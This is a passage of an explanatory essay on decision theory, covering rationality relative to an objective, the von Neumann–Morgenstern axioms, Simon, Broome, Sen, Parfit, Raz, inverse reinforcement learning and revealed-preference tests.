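# Rationality relative to an objective: why doing well by one goal does not show rationality about others

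## What does it mean to call an agent rational?

In everyday speech, "rational" is a general compliment, close to "sensible". Decision theorists, who study how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together, use it more narrowly to describe a relation between an agent and an objective. An objective is whatever standard someone scores the agent's choices by. A father who wants his daughter to beat him at chess plays moves that are terrible for winning but excellent for his own objective. So an agent can do very well by one objective and badly or erratically by another, and we learn little from hearing that an agent is rational unless the speaker names the objective.

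Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), describe decision theory as "a minimal account of rationality". The theory is deliberately limited to how an agent's attitudes should cohere, and leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

### From preferences to numbers

An agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable, and is indifferent when it ranks them level. (Many economists use "prefers" in a weaker sense, to mean that the agent would choose A over B.) These comparisons form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferences have both properties and the set of options is finite, each option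 can be given a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options ranked level. A rule that assigns numbers in this way is a utility function. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, call preference "the primitive expression of rationality" and treat utility as a convenient representation of it.

An agent that does not know how its choice will turn out needs to average over the possible outcomes, but numbers that only record an order can't meaningfully be averaged. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 does not change the agent's ranking of the outcomes, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

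To fix this, the numbers have to reflect how far apart the outcomes are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these gaps with lotteries. For example, suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. We offer the traveller a choice between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

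That sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the numbers would represent the same preferences. Lara Buchak, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares this to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. For the same reason, one person's numbers can't be compared with another's. Two travellers may have identical utility functions even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

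### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason for doing so, based on four conditions, or axioms, about preferences alone. These preferences range over lotteries as well as sure outcomes.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
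- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, to that agent, as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome C into both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Preferences that a utility function can represent in this way are called coherent. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything or to know what utility is.

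Each of the axioms can be disputed. Many philosophers deny that reason demands completeness, which would require an agent to have a view on, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for $10. This can sound absurd, though people take such a risk when they cross a street to pick up a $10 note. The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous challenge to independence in 1953, based on a pair of choices. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence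 forbids this combination of preferences, and no utility function over the dollar amounts can produce it. Many people who see this still find nothing irrational in holding both preferences.

All four axioms concern how an agent's preferences fit together, so an agent can meet them whatever it wants. A traveller can satisfy them whether she ranks Amsterdam above Cardiff or the reverse, and so can an agent who would rather lose money than gain it. Nor must a rational agent be selfish, though critics of economics often assume so. Blume and Easley reply that whether an agent has preferences is a separate issue from what it prefers, and that economists use preferences about other people to model both altruism and racism. A utility function summarises what an agent prefers, not what it should prefer.

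Some theorists hold that utility corresponds to something like strength of desire, and others that it is merely a convenient way to represent preferences. Blume and Easley explain why the second view limits prediction. If a preference ordering only redescribes the choices an agent makes from certain sets of options, then knowing that the agent is consistent across those sets permits no inference about what it would choose from a new one. To predict the new choice, an observer has to assume that beliefs and desires lie behind the choices and persist between them. Most working economists do assume this, regardless of the position they take when writing about method.

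### A courier with three routes

Suppose a courier can reach an address in three ways.

| Route | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 5 litres |
| B | 30 minutes | 3 litres |
| C | 40 minutes | 4 litres |

If the courier's objective is to save time, A is the rational choice. If it is to save fuel, B is the rational choice and A is the worst route on the list. The roads and the courier's driving are the same in both cases. Route C is a dominated option, meaning that another available option is better on at least one goal and at least as good on the rest. Here that option is B, which is quicker and uses less fuel. Anyone who wants to save both time and fuel will avoid C, however they weigh the two, but their choice between A and B depends on that weighing. A courier who is paid by the minute should still take C. Since one can find an objective to fit any behaviour in this way, it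 is unclear what "rational" rules out.

Whether a choice is rational depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its objective. Suppose route A crosses a bridge that sometimes closes, so the trip takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 60 when it is closed. Route B takes 30 minutes. A courier who thinks the bridge will be closed with probability p expects route A to take 20 + 40p minutes, so to minimise expected time, the courier should take A only if p is below 1/4. Two couriers with the same objective can therefore rationally take different routes if they have different beliefs about the bridge.

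"Saving time" is also an imprecise objective, because two couriers who both say they care about time can have different utility functions. Suppose they agree that the chance of closure is one half. One wants to minimise expected travel time and takes B, which averages 30 minutes against 40 for A. The other has a parcel that is worthless unless it arrives within 25 minutes, and takes A because it has an even chance of arriving in time, while B has no chance.

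Whether a choice is rational also depends on the available options. If route B is closed, a courier who wants to save fuel should take C, which uses 4 litres rather than 5. An onlooker who doesn't know about the closure sees the courier choose a route that is worse than B on both counts, and thinks the courier a fool. It can be harder to decide what counts as an option in other cases. Blume and Easley imagine a hungry but polite dinner guest who always takes the second-largest piece on the plate. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, he takes the medium. If only the small and the medium are left when the plate reaches him, he takes the small. His preference reverses if the options are described only as pieces of food, but his choices are consistent if the description includes whether each piece is the largest one left.

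### Simon's qualified senses of "rational"

A full statement has the form "rational by this objective, given these beliefs, among these options", but speakers usually leave most of it out. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed adding an adverb to "rational" to supply some of what is missing. A decision is organisationally rational if it serves the organisation's goals, and personally rational if it serves the individual's. It is objectively rational if it is the best way to achieve the given values in the given situation, and subjectively rational if it is the best way relative to what the decision-maker knows. If a courier burns 5 litres of fuel to get home early, the trip is personally rational, but it is organisationally irrational if the firm's goal is to save fuel. The two judgements don't contradict each other because they refer to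 different goals.

Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), calls behaviour substantively rational when it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" within given conditions and constraints. His example is finding the cheapest adequate diet. Given the price and composition of every food, the minimum intake of certain proteins, vitamins and minerals, and a range for calories, there is one right answer, which a standard computational method will find. That answer is no use to someone who wants the tastiest diet. Simon calls behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The distinction matters most when the best option exists but can't be found in practice. In the travelling-salesman problem (find the shortest tour of a list of cities), the number of possible tours grows far too fast for anyone to check them all, so useful advice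 concerns how to search for a good tour.

In the 1976 definition, rationality depends on the actor only through the actor's goals, and everything else belongs to the environment. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon had remarked that one may just as well treat the state of information as a characteristic of the decision-maker. Either classification works, but the information has to be included somewhere, as one of the laboratory results he discusses shows. Experimenters show people a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X, and reward them for each correct prediction of the next symbol. Always predicting X is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does it. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists who had served as subjects at the RAND Corporation. Other people look for a pattern, end up guessing X about 70% of the time, and are right only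 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their guesses are poor because the sequence is random, but looking for a pattern is sensible if they believe there is one, and any fault lies in that belief.

### Instrumental and epistemic rationality

Philosophers use different standards of rationality for choices and beliefs. Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to given ends, without judging the ends. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. Epistemic rationality is believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable.

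John Brunero and Niko Kolodny, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), describe a person who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a certain bottle holds gin, when it actually holds petrol. If she intends to mix it with tonic and drink it, her intention coheres with her desire and her belief, although the facts give her no reason to drink it. Whether her belief is reasonable depends on her evidence. A gin label on the bottle would excuse her mistake, unless the bottle also smelled strongly of petrol.

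The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a button will do it. His intention to press the button is perfectly coherent. Theories that ground reasons in desires imply that he ought to press it, while on theories that ground reasons in what is valuable, this is presumably false. Way raises a milder form of the worry, that some ends can only be reached by doing something wicked or crazy, which a person ought not to do whatever the end. Philosophers have long disputed whether practical reason includes more than fitting means to ends. Decision theory can leave the question open because it takes the ends as given, but the madman's case shows that calling someone instrumentally rational does not imply approval of their ends or actions.

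In practice, epistemic and instrumental rationality need each other. Keith Stanovich, in Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, a review of Steven Pinker's 2021 book *Rationality*, notes that we must act on beliefs that reflect reality to fulfil our goals. The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the further view that epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality in the service of one goal, having true beliefs. (A Harvard seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), sets his definitions of the two kinds side by side.) Someone who does not want to know how a film ends has no goal that a true belief about the ending would serve, but if a friend blurts it out, they still have every reason to believe it. If Kelly is right, rationality is not entirely relative to an objective, because evidence bears on what an agent should believe whatever its goals are,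 and the objective matters when the agent has to choose.

### Whose objective?

People who name an objective often fail to notice whose it is. The agent's own objective is what it is trying to achieve, while its assigned objective is what someone else has told it to pursue. An observer may score the agent by either of these or by a different objective.

Suppose the courier's firm tells its drivers to save fuel, but this driver would rather get home early. The customer rates the delivery only on how soon the parcel arrives. The driver takes route A. The firm's fuel log shows the worst available result, the customer gives the highest available rating, and both records are accurate. The next day, another driver follows the firm's instruction and takes route B. The firm is satisfied, but the customer marks the driver down for being slow.

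A driver can score badly on the assigned objective for different reasons. The driver on route A may have understood the instruction to save fuel but wanted to get home early, or may have wanted to save fuel and misread the map. A better map would fix the misreading, but it would only make it easier for a driver who wants to get home early to ignore the firm. A good score is no more reliable as a guide to what the driver wants. The customer can give the driver on A full marks because the driver's goal and the customer's called for the same road on this trip. On a day when the quickest way home does not pass the customer's door, the two goals will call for different roads.

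## If some objective fits any behaviour, what does "rational" rule out?

If an observer may choose the objective after watching an agent act, as with the courier paid by the minute, they can find one that makes any course of action best. Calling the agent "rational by some objective" therefore rules out no behaviour. Philosophers call this the emptiness problem.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

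In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed how to describe any behaviour as maximising utility. The method works even for a robot that only twitches. Each possible outcome is a whole history, the complete record of what the robot observes and does. The history the robot actually produces is assigned a utility of 1, and every other possible history a utility of 0. The robot therefore maximises utility, although it has no goal in the ordinary sense and never compares one action with another.

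Shah's own version scores the robot step by step. It uses the robot's policy, the rule that fixes what it does in each situation. For a history so far h and an action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step, and any different behaviour scores less. The recipe needs a fix if an action can end the run. Suppose the robot's first twitch breaks it, so it scores 1 in total. If it had held still, it would have scored 0 at the first step, but it could then have followed its policy for five more steps and scored 5. The fix is to give 0 to every step after a departure from the policy. Holding still then scores 0 in total, so the twitch that breaks the robot is again its best action, with a score of 1.

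The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not rule out any behaviour if, as Shah assumes, a policy leads to one known history with no chance involved. Continuity and independence concern lotteries, so they do not apply. A ranking that puts the actual history first and ties all the others below it satisfies the remaining axioms, completeness and transitivity.

Shah was answering the argument that a very capable AI system will make no mistakes that people could exploit, and will therefore pursue goals. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot either, so the argument needs another premise, such as that people will build these systems to get particular results.

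Nobody can use the robot's utility function to predict its next twitch, because writing the function down requires already knowing how the robot twitches. By contrast, the hypothesis that a courier wants to save fuel implies that she will take route B and that she will switch to C if B closes, and either prediction could turn out false.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, meet the same problem with an even simpler function, a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. Any behaviour maximises it. They note that treating a thing as an agent with this function leads to no false predictions, but only because it leads to no substantive predictions. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would adopt different policies under at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. A robot that twitches by the same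 rule however its surroundings work fails this test. The test is weak, though, because a device that changes its rule for no purpose would pass it and still maximise a constant function.

### Turning a cycle into a ranking

Shah's recipe relies on describing outcomes in great detail, but even a little added detail can make preferences that seem to break the axioms consistent with them. The philosopher John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home (H) than visit Rome (R), would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering (M), and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. A utility function would need u(H) > u(R) > u(M) > u(H), which makes u(H) larger than itself, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

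Maurice replies that he has four outcomes in mind. Staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering (Hm) would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when the alternative was Rome (Hr) would not. His ranking is Hr, then R, then M, then Hm, and the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it.

The same device works on Allais's gambles. Suppose a person's utilities for winnings equal the dollar amounts, except that winning nothing after passing up a certain $2,400 is a separate and painful outcome, worth −1,000. The gamble in the first choice is then worth 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2,399, just short of the certain 2,400. Neither option in the second choice is certain, so winning nothing there is worth 0. The 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 825 and the 34% chance of $2,400 is worth 816. Both common preferences, for the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33%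 chance of $2,500 in the second, now maximise expected utility.

Such redescriptions are often fair. In a hypothetical example from an essay by the research group AI Impacts, an airline boasts to a passenger that it has "money pumped" her, meaning it has led her through a series of trades that she accepted one by one but that left her poorer. She paid to fly out, paid to fly home, and is back where she began with less money. She isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. Someone who looked only at her final location and bank balance would miss that.

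It is hard to decide which distinctions between outcomes to allow. Every choice happens at some time and against some alternative, so someone defending Maurice can always claim that the evening at home he accepted in March is a different outcome from the one he refused in April. If every distinction is allowed, no sequence of choices can violate transitivity.

### Broome's argument that consistency already judges ends

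In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this problem to argue against a popular middle position. Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, believe that no preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. They think it is irrational to prefer doing B to doing A if you prefer the result of A and do not otherwise care which you do. They also think it is irrational to violate consistency conditions such as transitivity. People generally take the axioms of decision theory to state these conditions.

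Transitivity excludes Maurice's cycle only if something stops him from splitting "home" into two outcomes and ranking them far apart. Broome considers two rules that would stop him. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets Maurice distinguish outcomes however he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in such a way. Suppose that looking like a coward is not a good enough reason for a preference. Under the first rule, Hr and Hm are the same outcome, so the cycle returns. Under the second, they are different outcomes, but Maurice must be indifferent between them, which he can't be while he ranks R and M between them.

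With either rule, transitivity constrains preferences only because someone has already judged the preference for Hr over Hm irrational in itself, which no Humean can accept. If Broome is right, anyone who uses a theory meant to test only whether preferences fit together is already judging ends, at least by deciding which differences an agent may care about.

Transitivity still applies to Maurice's ranking of the four outcomes, as a moderate Humean might point out, but the ranking contains preferences that no choice could reveal. One of the outcomes, for example, is staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, because the alternative to staying at home would then be mountaineering, not Rome. Broome concludes that the moderate must accept any pattern among the preferences that an agent could act on.

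The more promising reply is that facts about Maurice determine how to describe his options. James Dreier, a philosopher who defends the moderate position, would ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home means turning down the mountains. If he does, his preferences are consistent. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational. Transitivity then rules out some preferences without our having to decide what Maurice ought to care about.

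Dreier proposes checking whether Maurice would prefer Hr to M if he could somehow choose between them. This check can go wrong. A woman could have the same cycle of preferences because she loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and becomes homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. She therefore treats Rome as two outcomes and home as one. Her ranking, from best to worst, is Rome instead of the mountains, the mountains, home, and Rome instead of home. She would not prefer Hr to M, so she fails Dreier's check, yet her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. She and Maurice make identical choices, so an observer would have to know what each of them cares about to describe their options correctly.

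### Sen on choices that only look inconsistent

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. Economists commonly require that an agent who picks one option over another never pick the rejected option from a different menu that also contains the first. The guest breaks this rule, because she picks an apple over nothing when there are two apples and nothing over the same apple when there is one, but nobody who knows about table manners would find her inconsistent.

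In another of Sen's cases, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would never take the cocaine, but the offer changes his beliefs about the host. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that a single ranking can explain both decisions. The guest ranks tea in a drug-free house first, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and then cocaine. When the invitation mentions only tea, accepting could bring him the first or the third outcome, and he is willing to take the chance. Once the host mentions cocaine, accepting tea is certain to bring the third, which he ranks below staying at home.

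Bossert and Suzumura accept Sen's point but think economists can still test choices for consistency if they state the outside norm. They write a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the norm forbids on that menu. The chosen option must then be at least as good as every option the norm permits. For the dinner guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. Her choices now fit a simple liking for apples. Other choices would fail the test. If she took an apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of three, with no norm against taking one from either, no ranking would fit her choices.

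But Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of prohibitions, so long as each menu keeps at least one permitted option. An observer could therefore write a norm that forbids everything except what the agent chose, and every agent would pass the test. They say they do not endorse arbitrary norms. The test is only informative if the observer has evidence for the norm besides the choices it is meant to explain, such as other guests following the same rule of etiquette. Sen's cases show that a list of choices is not enough to determine what counts as consistent.

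### Can an end itself be irrational?

Broome's argument pushes the Humean towards judging some preferences, but the larger dispute is whether anyone can judge them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume allowed only two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, such as fear of a burglar in an empty house. Or a person acting on it may choose means that won't achieve the end, because they are mistaken about causes and effects. Hume thought that even in these cases the fault strictly lies in the judgement. If neither applies, the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" the passion. His most famous example is that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

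The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a desire may be irrational because it gives no reason to act. He is replying to Hume, who took reasoning to be concerned only with truth and falsity, and a desire can't be false. Parfit's answer is that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. He uses "irrational" broadly, to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree.

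He tolerates most odd desires, and doesn't think it irrational to love or hate cold showers or to strongly dislike squeaking chalk. He calls the wish for parsley on the moon, an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". He even defends couples who want to die at the height of their ecstasy, since they may reasonably think its decay worth avoiding. He mainly criticises preferences about which pains and pleasures to have.

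Parfit's central example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when planning ahead, he chooses an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. His plans are also coherent, since a utility function that counts pain on every day except future Tuesdays represents them. Parfit still thinks the man is irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains, and its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

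Nobody has this attitude, but Parfit compares it with attitudes that people do have. Many people care less about pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now, which counts as one and a half weeks to him, over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Caring more about the near future or one's own community may be defensible, but Parfit finds it irrational for concern to drop sharply at an arbitrary line when the suffering on either side is the same.

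### Replies on behalf of Hume

The philosopher Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man, and a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), sets out her case in order to answer it. She describes two versions of him. In the first, which is Parfit's, his preferences change at midnight. It is then almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday and his earlier selves were plotting against that agent, which looks more like a conflict between agents than a mistake by one of them. In the second, he stays indifferent during Tuesday itself. Street suggests that this man, whom she calls Indy, would feel the pain with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals and so would not suffer from it in the ordinary way. It therefore seems quite sensible for him to choose to have his pain on Tuesdays.

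The post replies that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. To separate the day from the feeling, the post proposes a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would make Indy fully experience the suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday, so that his detachment couldn't help him. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

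This does isolate the preference Parfit had in mind, but the verdict on it is still an intuition. *Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism*, a 1996 doctoral dissertation, objects to the whole method because examples of supposedly irrational desires appeal to intuitions that many people will not share in every case. It also argues that some disputes about final ends are really about whether something is a means to, or part of, something else the person wants. It adds that a Humean need not tell people to act on every passing desire, because instrumental rationality can serve the ends the agent considers most important.

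None of this proves Parfit wrong. He objects that the Tuesday man can give no reason for preferring the greater pain. A Humean answers that reasons come to an end somewhere, and that nobody can give a further reason for minding pain on Wednesdays either. They disagree about whether a basic concern needs a justification, and no further facts about the man would settle that.

### Raz on ends and reasons

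In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Joseph Raz (2005) argues that having an end does not in itself give someone a reason to take the means to it. If it did, a would-be murderer could give himself a reason to buy poison simply by deciding to kill someone. Raz holds that the murderer has no such reason, not even a weak or outweighed one. People can also have reasons to take the means to things they do not want. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old child. She still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food.

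Yet people are irrational when they neglect the means to their ends. A woman who has resolved to buy a car, and knows she can't get it without making an offer, is irrational if she has no intention of making one, whether or not the car is worth buying. A murderer who forgot to get the poison would be irrational in the same way. Raz has to explain how they can be irrational if their ends give them no reasons.

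A common explanation is that reason forbids intending an end while refusing the means, so you can comply by giving up the end. Raz thinks this still implies that the murderer has some reason to buy poison, which it was meant to avoid. If he has a reason to avoid the forbidden combination, buying poison is one way of acting on that reason. Raz's own explanation is that the irrational person is functioning badly. The woman is a less effective agent because her deliberation has failed to take her from an end to the steps it requires. She need not have acted against any reason, and the result of such a failure may be better than success would have been, as when the murderer never gets round to buying poison.

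Raz does allow ends some influence, provided the pursuit is worthwhile to begin with. Choosing one of several equally worthwhile pursuits can give certain actions a point they would otherwise lack. For example, buying a rare stamp may be worthwhile for a stamp collector but pointless for someone else.

### What each view commits one to

All these writers can agree on judgements that start from a given objective. If a courier wants to save fuel, knows the roads and has all three routes open, then taking A or C is a mistake. Such judgements rule out a great deal, whatever theory of ends one holds. "Rational" becomes empty only when the observer chooses the objective, or the description of the outcomes, to fit what the agent has already done.

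Philosophers disagree about how much of an agent's rationality we assess when we judge its choices against its objective. An extreme Humean thinks this is all there is to assess, and that no pattern of preferences is open to criticism. A moderate Humean can also criticise preferences that conflict, but needs to know which differences the agent cares about, and its choices alone don't reveal this. Broome and Parfit hold that we can also ask whether the objective itself is rational to have. For Raz, how well an agent functions is assessed relative to its ends, but its reasons depend on what is worth doing.

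Suppose Parfit's man means to book the agonising operation for Tuesday, gets muddled, and books the milder one for Wednesday. Either kind of Humean would say that his plan was rational and his booking was a mistake. Parfit would say that the plan was irrational and that the man mistakenly booked the operation he had more reason to choose. Raz can agree that the Wednesday operation was the better result and still count the muddle as a failure of rationality, because the man did not carry out his plan.

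## How can an observer tell which objective an agent is pursuing?

To judge a courier's choice of route, an observer usually has to work out her objective first, and the obvious evidence is her behavior. Computer scientists study a formal version of this task, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores states or actions at each step, and a program learns a policy that achieves a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

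The main obstacle is that many reward functions can fit the same policy, as Ng and Russell (2000) explain in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, a constant utility function for which every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out in an account of their work.

Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good. But it is only a rule of thumb, since a courier who slightly prefers to save fuel may drive exactly like one who cares about little else.

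An observer can learn more about an agent's objective by watching it in new conditions. A courier who takes route A may want to save time, or she may like the view from the bridge. Seeing whether she still takes route A when roadworks slow it down would help to separate these explanations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. It shows that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting later rewards. This works because the observer already knows how the agent turns its objective into actions, which is usually also in doubt when the agent is a person.

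### When the agent may be making mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a planner p paired with a reward function R. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Even an observer who knows an agent's policy π completely cannot tell from π alone which reward function the agent is pursuing. For any reward function, there is a planner that maps it to π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

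Suppose a diner who can have fruit or cake at each meal always takes fruit at lunch and cake at dinner. If he is never indifferent between them, he could have any of four objectives, since each fits his choices given the right pattern of mistakes.

| Better for him at lunch | Better for him at dinner | What his planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Cake | Picks the better food at both meals |
| Cake | Fruit | Picks the worse food at both meals |
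| Fruit | Fruit | Picks the better food at lunch and the worse at dinner |
| Cake | Cake | Picks the worse food at lunch and the better at dinner |

A man who eats healthily at lunch and has cake in the evening might like variety and be choosing perfectly, or he might be a perfect minimiser who always chooses what he wants least. He might want to eat healthily but give in to temptation by the evening, or want cake all day but lose his nerve at lunch. He might also want nothing in particular and eat from habit. Observing more meals does not help, because with n meals there are 2ⁿ possible objectives of this kind, and his choices exclude none of them.

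All these accounts predict the same choices. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the result, calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical". A restaurant that only needs to know how much cake to bake can use any of these accounts. But a friend ordering dinner for the diner has to choose between them, because the diner should get cake if he likes variety and fruit if he is trying to eat healthily.

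When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and objective together by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. They find that this does not pick out the right pair, because it can't distinguish an objective from its exact opposite. Adding two minus signs turns a program for a maximiser of R into one for a minimiser of −R, so the two are almost equally simple. The same change can be made to a program for a biased planner.

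Simplicity also favours accounts that explain nothing. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The account on which the diner eats from habit contains hardly anything else, and the same is true of Shah's construction, in which he perfectly maximises a reward of 1 for whatever he does. An account that most people would accept needs extra detail about the agent's actual weaknesses. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of those people would have to include the strength of the effect for each product.

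Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it. Their measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the right account is the shortest. But the trick with the minus signs works in any reasonable language.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that a tired person is more likely to give in to temptation than to aim at what he dislikes. But when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

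So an observer needs to make some assumption about how the agent chooses. With one in place, behaviour can count heavily against an objective.

### Could one utility function explain these purchases?

Economists assume that a shopper buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford. They then ask whether a single utility function could explain all her purchases. The example below is a scaled-up version of one in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021).

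In week 1, apples cost $0.50 and buns cost $1, and a shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 8 buns. In week 2, apples cost $1 and buns cost $0.50, and she spends $10 on 10 apples.

| | Cost of 4 apples and 8 buns | Cost of 10 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $10 (bought) | $5 |
| Week 2 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

In week 1 she could have had the 10 apples and kept $5 to buy more food. If she always likes having more, she must prefer the mixed basket to the apples. In week 2 she could have had the mixed basket and kept $2, so she must prefer the apples to the mixed basket. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

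If she had bought 2 apples and 16 buns in week 2, also for $10, her choices would not have conflicted. She would still have passed over the first basket in week 2, but she could not have bought the new basket in week 1, when it would have cost $17 and she had only $10 to spend.

The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A shopper buys basket xₜ at prices pₜ, at which any basket x costs pₜ·x. She reveals a direct preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning she could have afforded xₛ when she bought xₜ. GARP forbids loops, so if a chain of these comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ must not have been strictly cheaper than xₛ when she bought xₛ.

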